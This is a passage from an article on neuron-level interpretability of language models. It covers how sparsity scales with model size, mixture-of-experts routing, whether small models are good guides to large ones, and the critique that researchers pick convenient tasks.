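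Tigges and colleagues also removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at each token, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Work outside Goodfire supports this kind of sparsity. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from SAEs. Shone and Dunlap also favour a return to neurons, as the section on athletes described.

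To see how sparsity changes with size, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In each of the four families of ordinary, or dense, models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
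| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. If 3% of the neurons in the largest Gemma model could not be interpreted, as Cammarata estimated for Qwen3-32B, about 8,600 unexplained neurons would contribute to each token. This makes Nanda's worry about completeness more concrete. However, the removal test measures average loss on text, and a single narrow behaviour may depend on far fewer neurons.

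The router in a mixture-of-experts model can also make neurons look cleaner, much as a narrow corpus does. Each expert receives only some of the tokens, so its neurons have fewer chances to respond to something unrelated. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent cleanness therefore came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai did not test this on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends less on the token itself, and left the 90% claim to a later labelling study.

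### When a small model is the worse guide

According to thezvi, Cammarata argues that bigger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. If he is right, a researcher who picks a small model for simplicity may get neurons that are harder to interpret. The failure to explain the lookup of athletes in Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model that could do the task, might then be weaker evidence about larger models than it seemed.

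A model that can only just do a task may also be harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the mechanisms for line breaks were clear because Claude 3.5 Haiku does the task so well. They recommend studying behaviours that a model performs consistently well and that were common in its training data. This favours a larger model for recalling athletes, but not for every task. Earlier work found signs that even a Pythia model with 70 million parameters had learned to predict line breaks.

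Architecture may matter more than size in making neurons hard to interpret. In the InceptionV1 experiments, smaller versions of the improved network had neurons for broader concepts, but these neurons were still interpretable. An old model may therefore be a worse guide to larger models than a modern one of the same size. In a tennis testbed, for example, a small modern model might have one neuron for tennis players where a larger one has separate neurons for left-handers and doubles specialists. The small model would then be a fair guide to the larger one's general arrangement, but not to its finer concepts.

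In a larger model, more neurons contribute to each token, so following a computation from beginning to end takes more work even if every neuron is easier to name. A sensible compromise is to run the same testbed on several sizes of model from one family, with the same prompts, tools and labelling rules. Any differences are then much more likely to come from size.

### The objection that researchers pick convenient tasks

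The criticism that researchers choose tasks their tools can solve still applies when the model is large. Stephen Casper made this criticism in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), where he objected to the field's reliance on toy problems and hand-picked examples. The greater-than task is an obvious target for it, because anyone can write down the rule before looking inside the model.

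Selection of this kind can hide a very low success rate. Suppose a method can explain one behaviour in ten. A researcher will need ten attempts on average to find a success, and can then publish a convincing paper about it. The paper may be correct, but readers who see only the successes can't tell that the method usually fails.

Not every study of a narrow task reports a full explanation. Lieberum and colleagues chose a task that the smaller Chinchilla models could not do, and they reported that their explanation was only partial. The athletes study used a simple task and reported a failure to explain the lookup. Such results show more about the limits of the tools than another success would have.

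Gurnee and colleagues reply instead that researchers should choose tasks that are natural for the model, even if people find other tasks more interesting. Line breaking is such a task, and the team's first guesses about what to probe were wrong, so the mechanism was not obvious in advance. But they also prefer tasks with clear mechanisms and easily checked answers, so they are still selecting favourable cases. Their success does not show how clear the mechanisms are for behaviours that a model performs unreliably, or for concepts such as deception, which have no simple answer key.

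Cammarata draws the opposite conclusion and would study the whole network. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he argues that this may be easier than isolating the parts people care about most, because each explanation limits what the neighbouring ones can be. He thinks "deception" may be a useful starting point, but the components contributing to it probably have a finer structure that researchers will discover only by looking.

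It is fair to criticize studying a neuron on one subject alone, as the baseball neuron in Pythia showed. But there are no known correct answers against which to check a map of the whole network, and neighbouring explanations can agree and still be wrong. Researchers can use narrow testbeds to check parts of such a map. For example, if an agent describes a neuron in Qwen3-32B as active for left-handed tennis players, a researcher can test the description on a balanced list of players who were not in the agent's examples.
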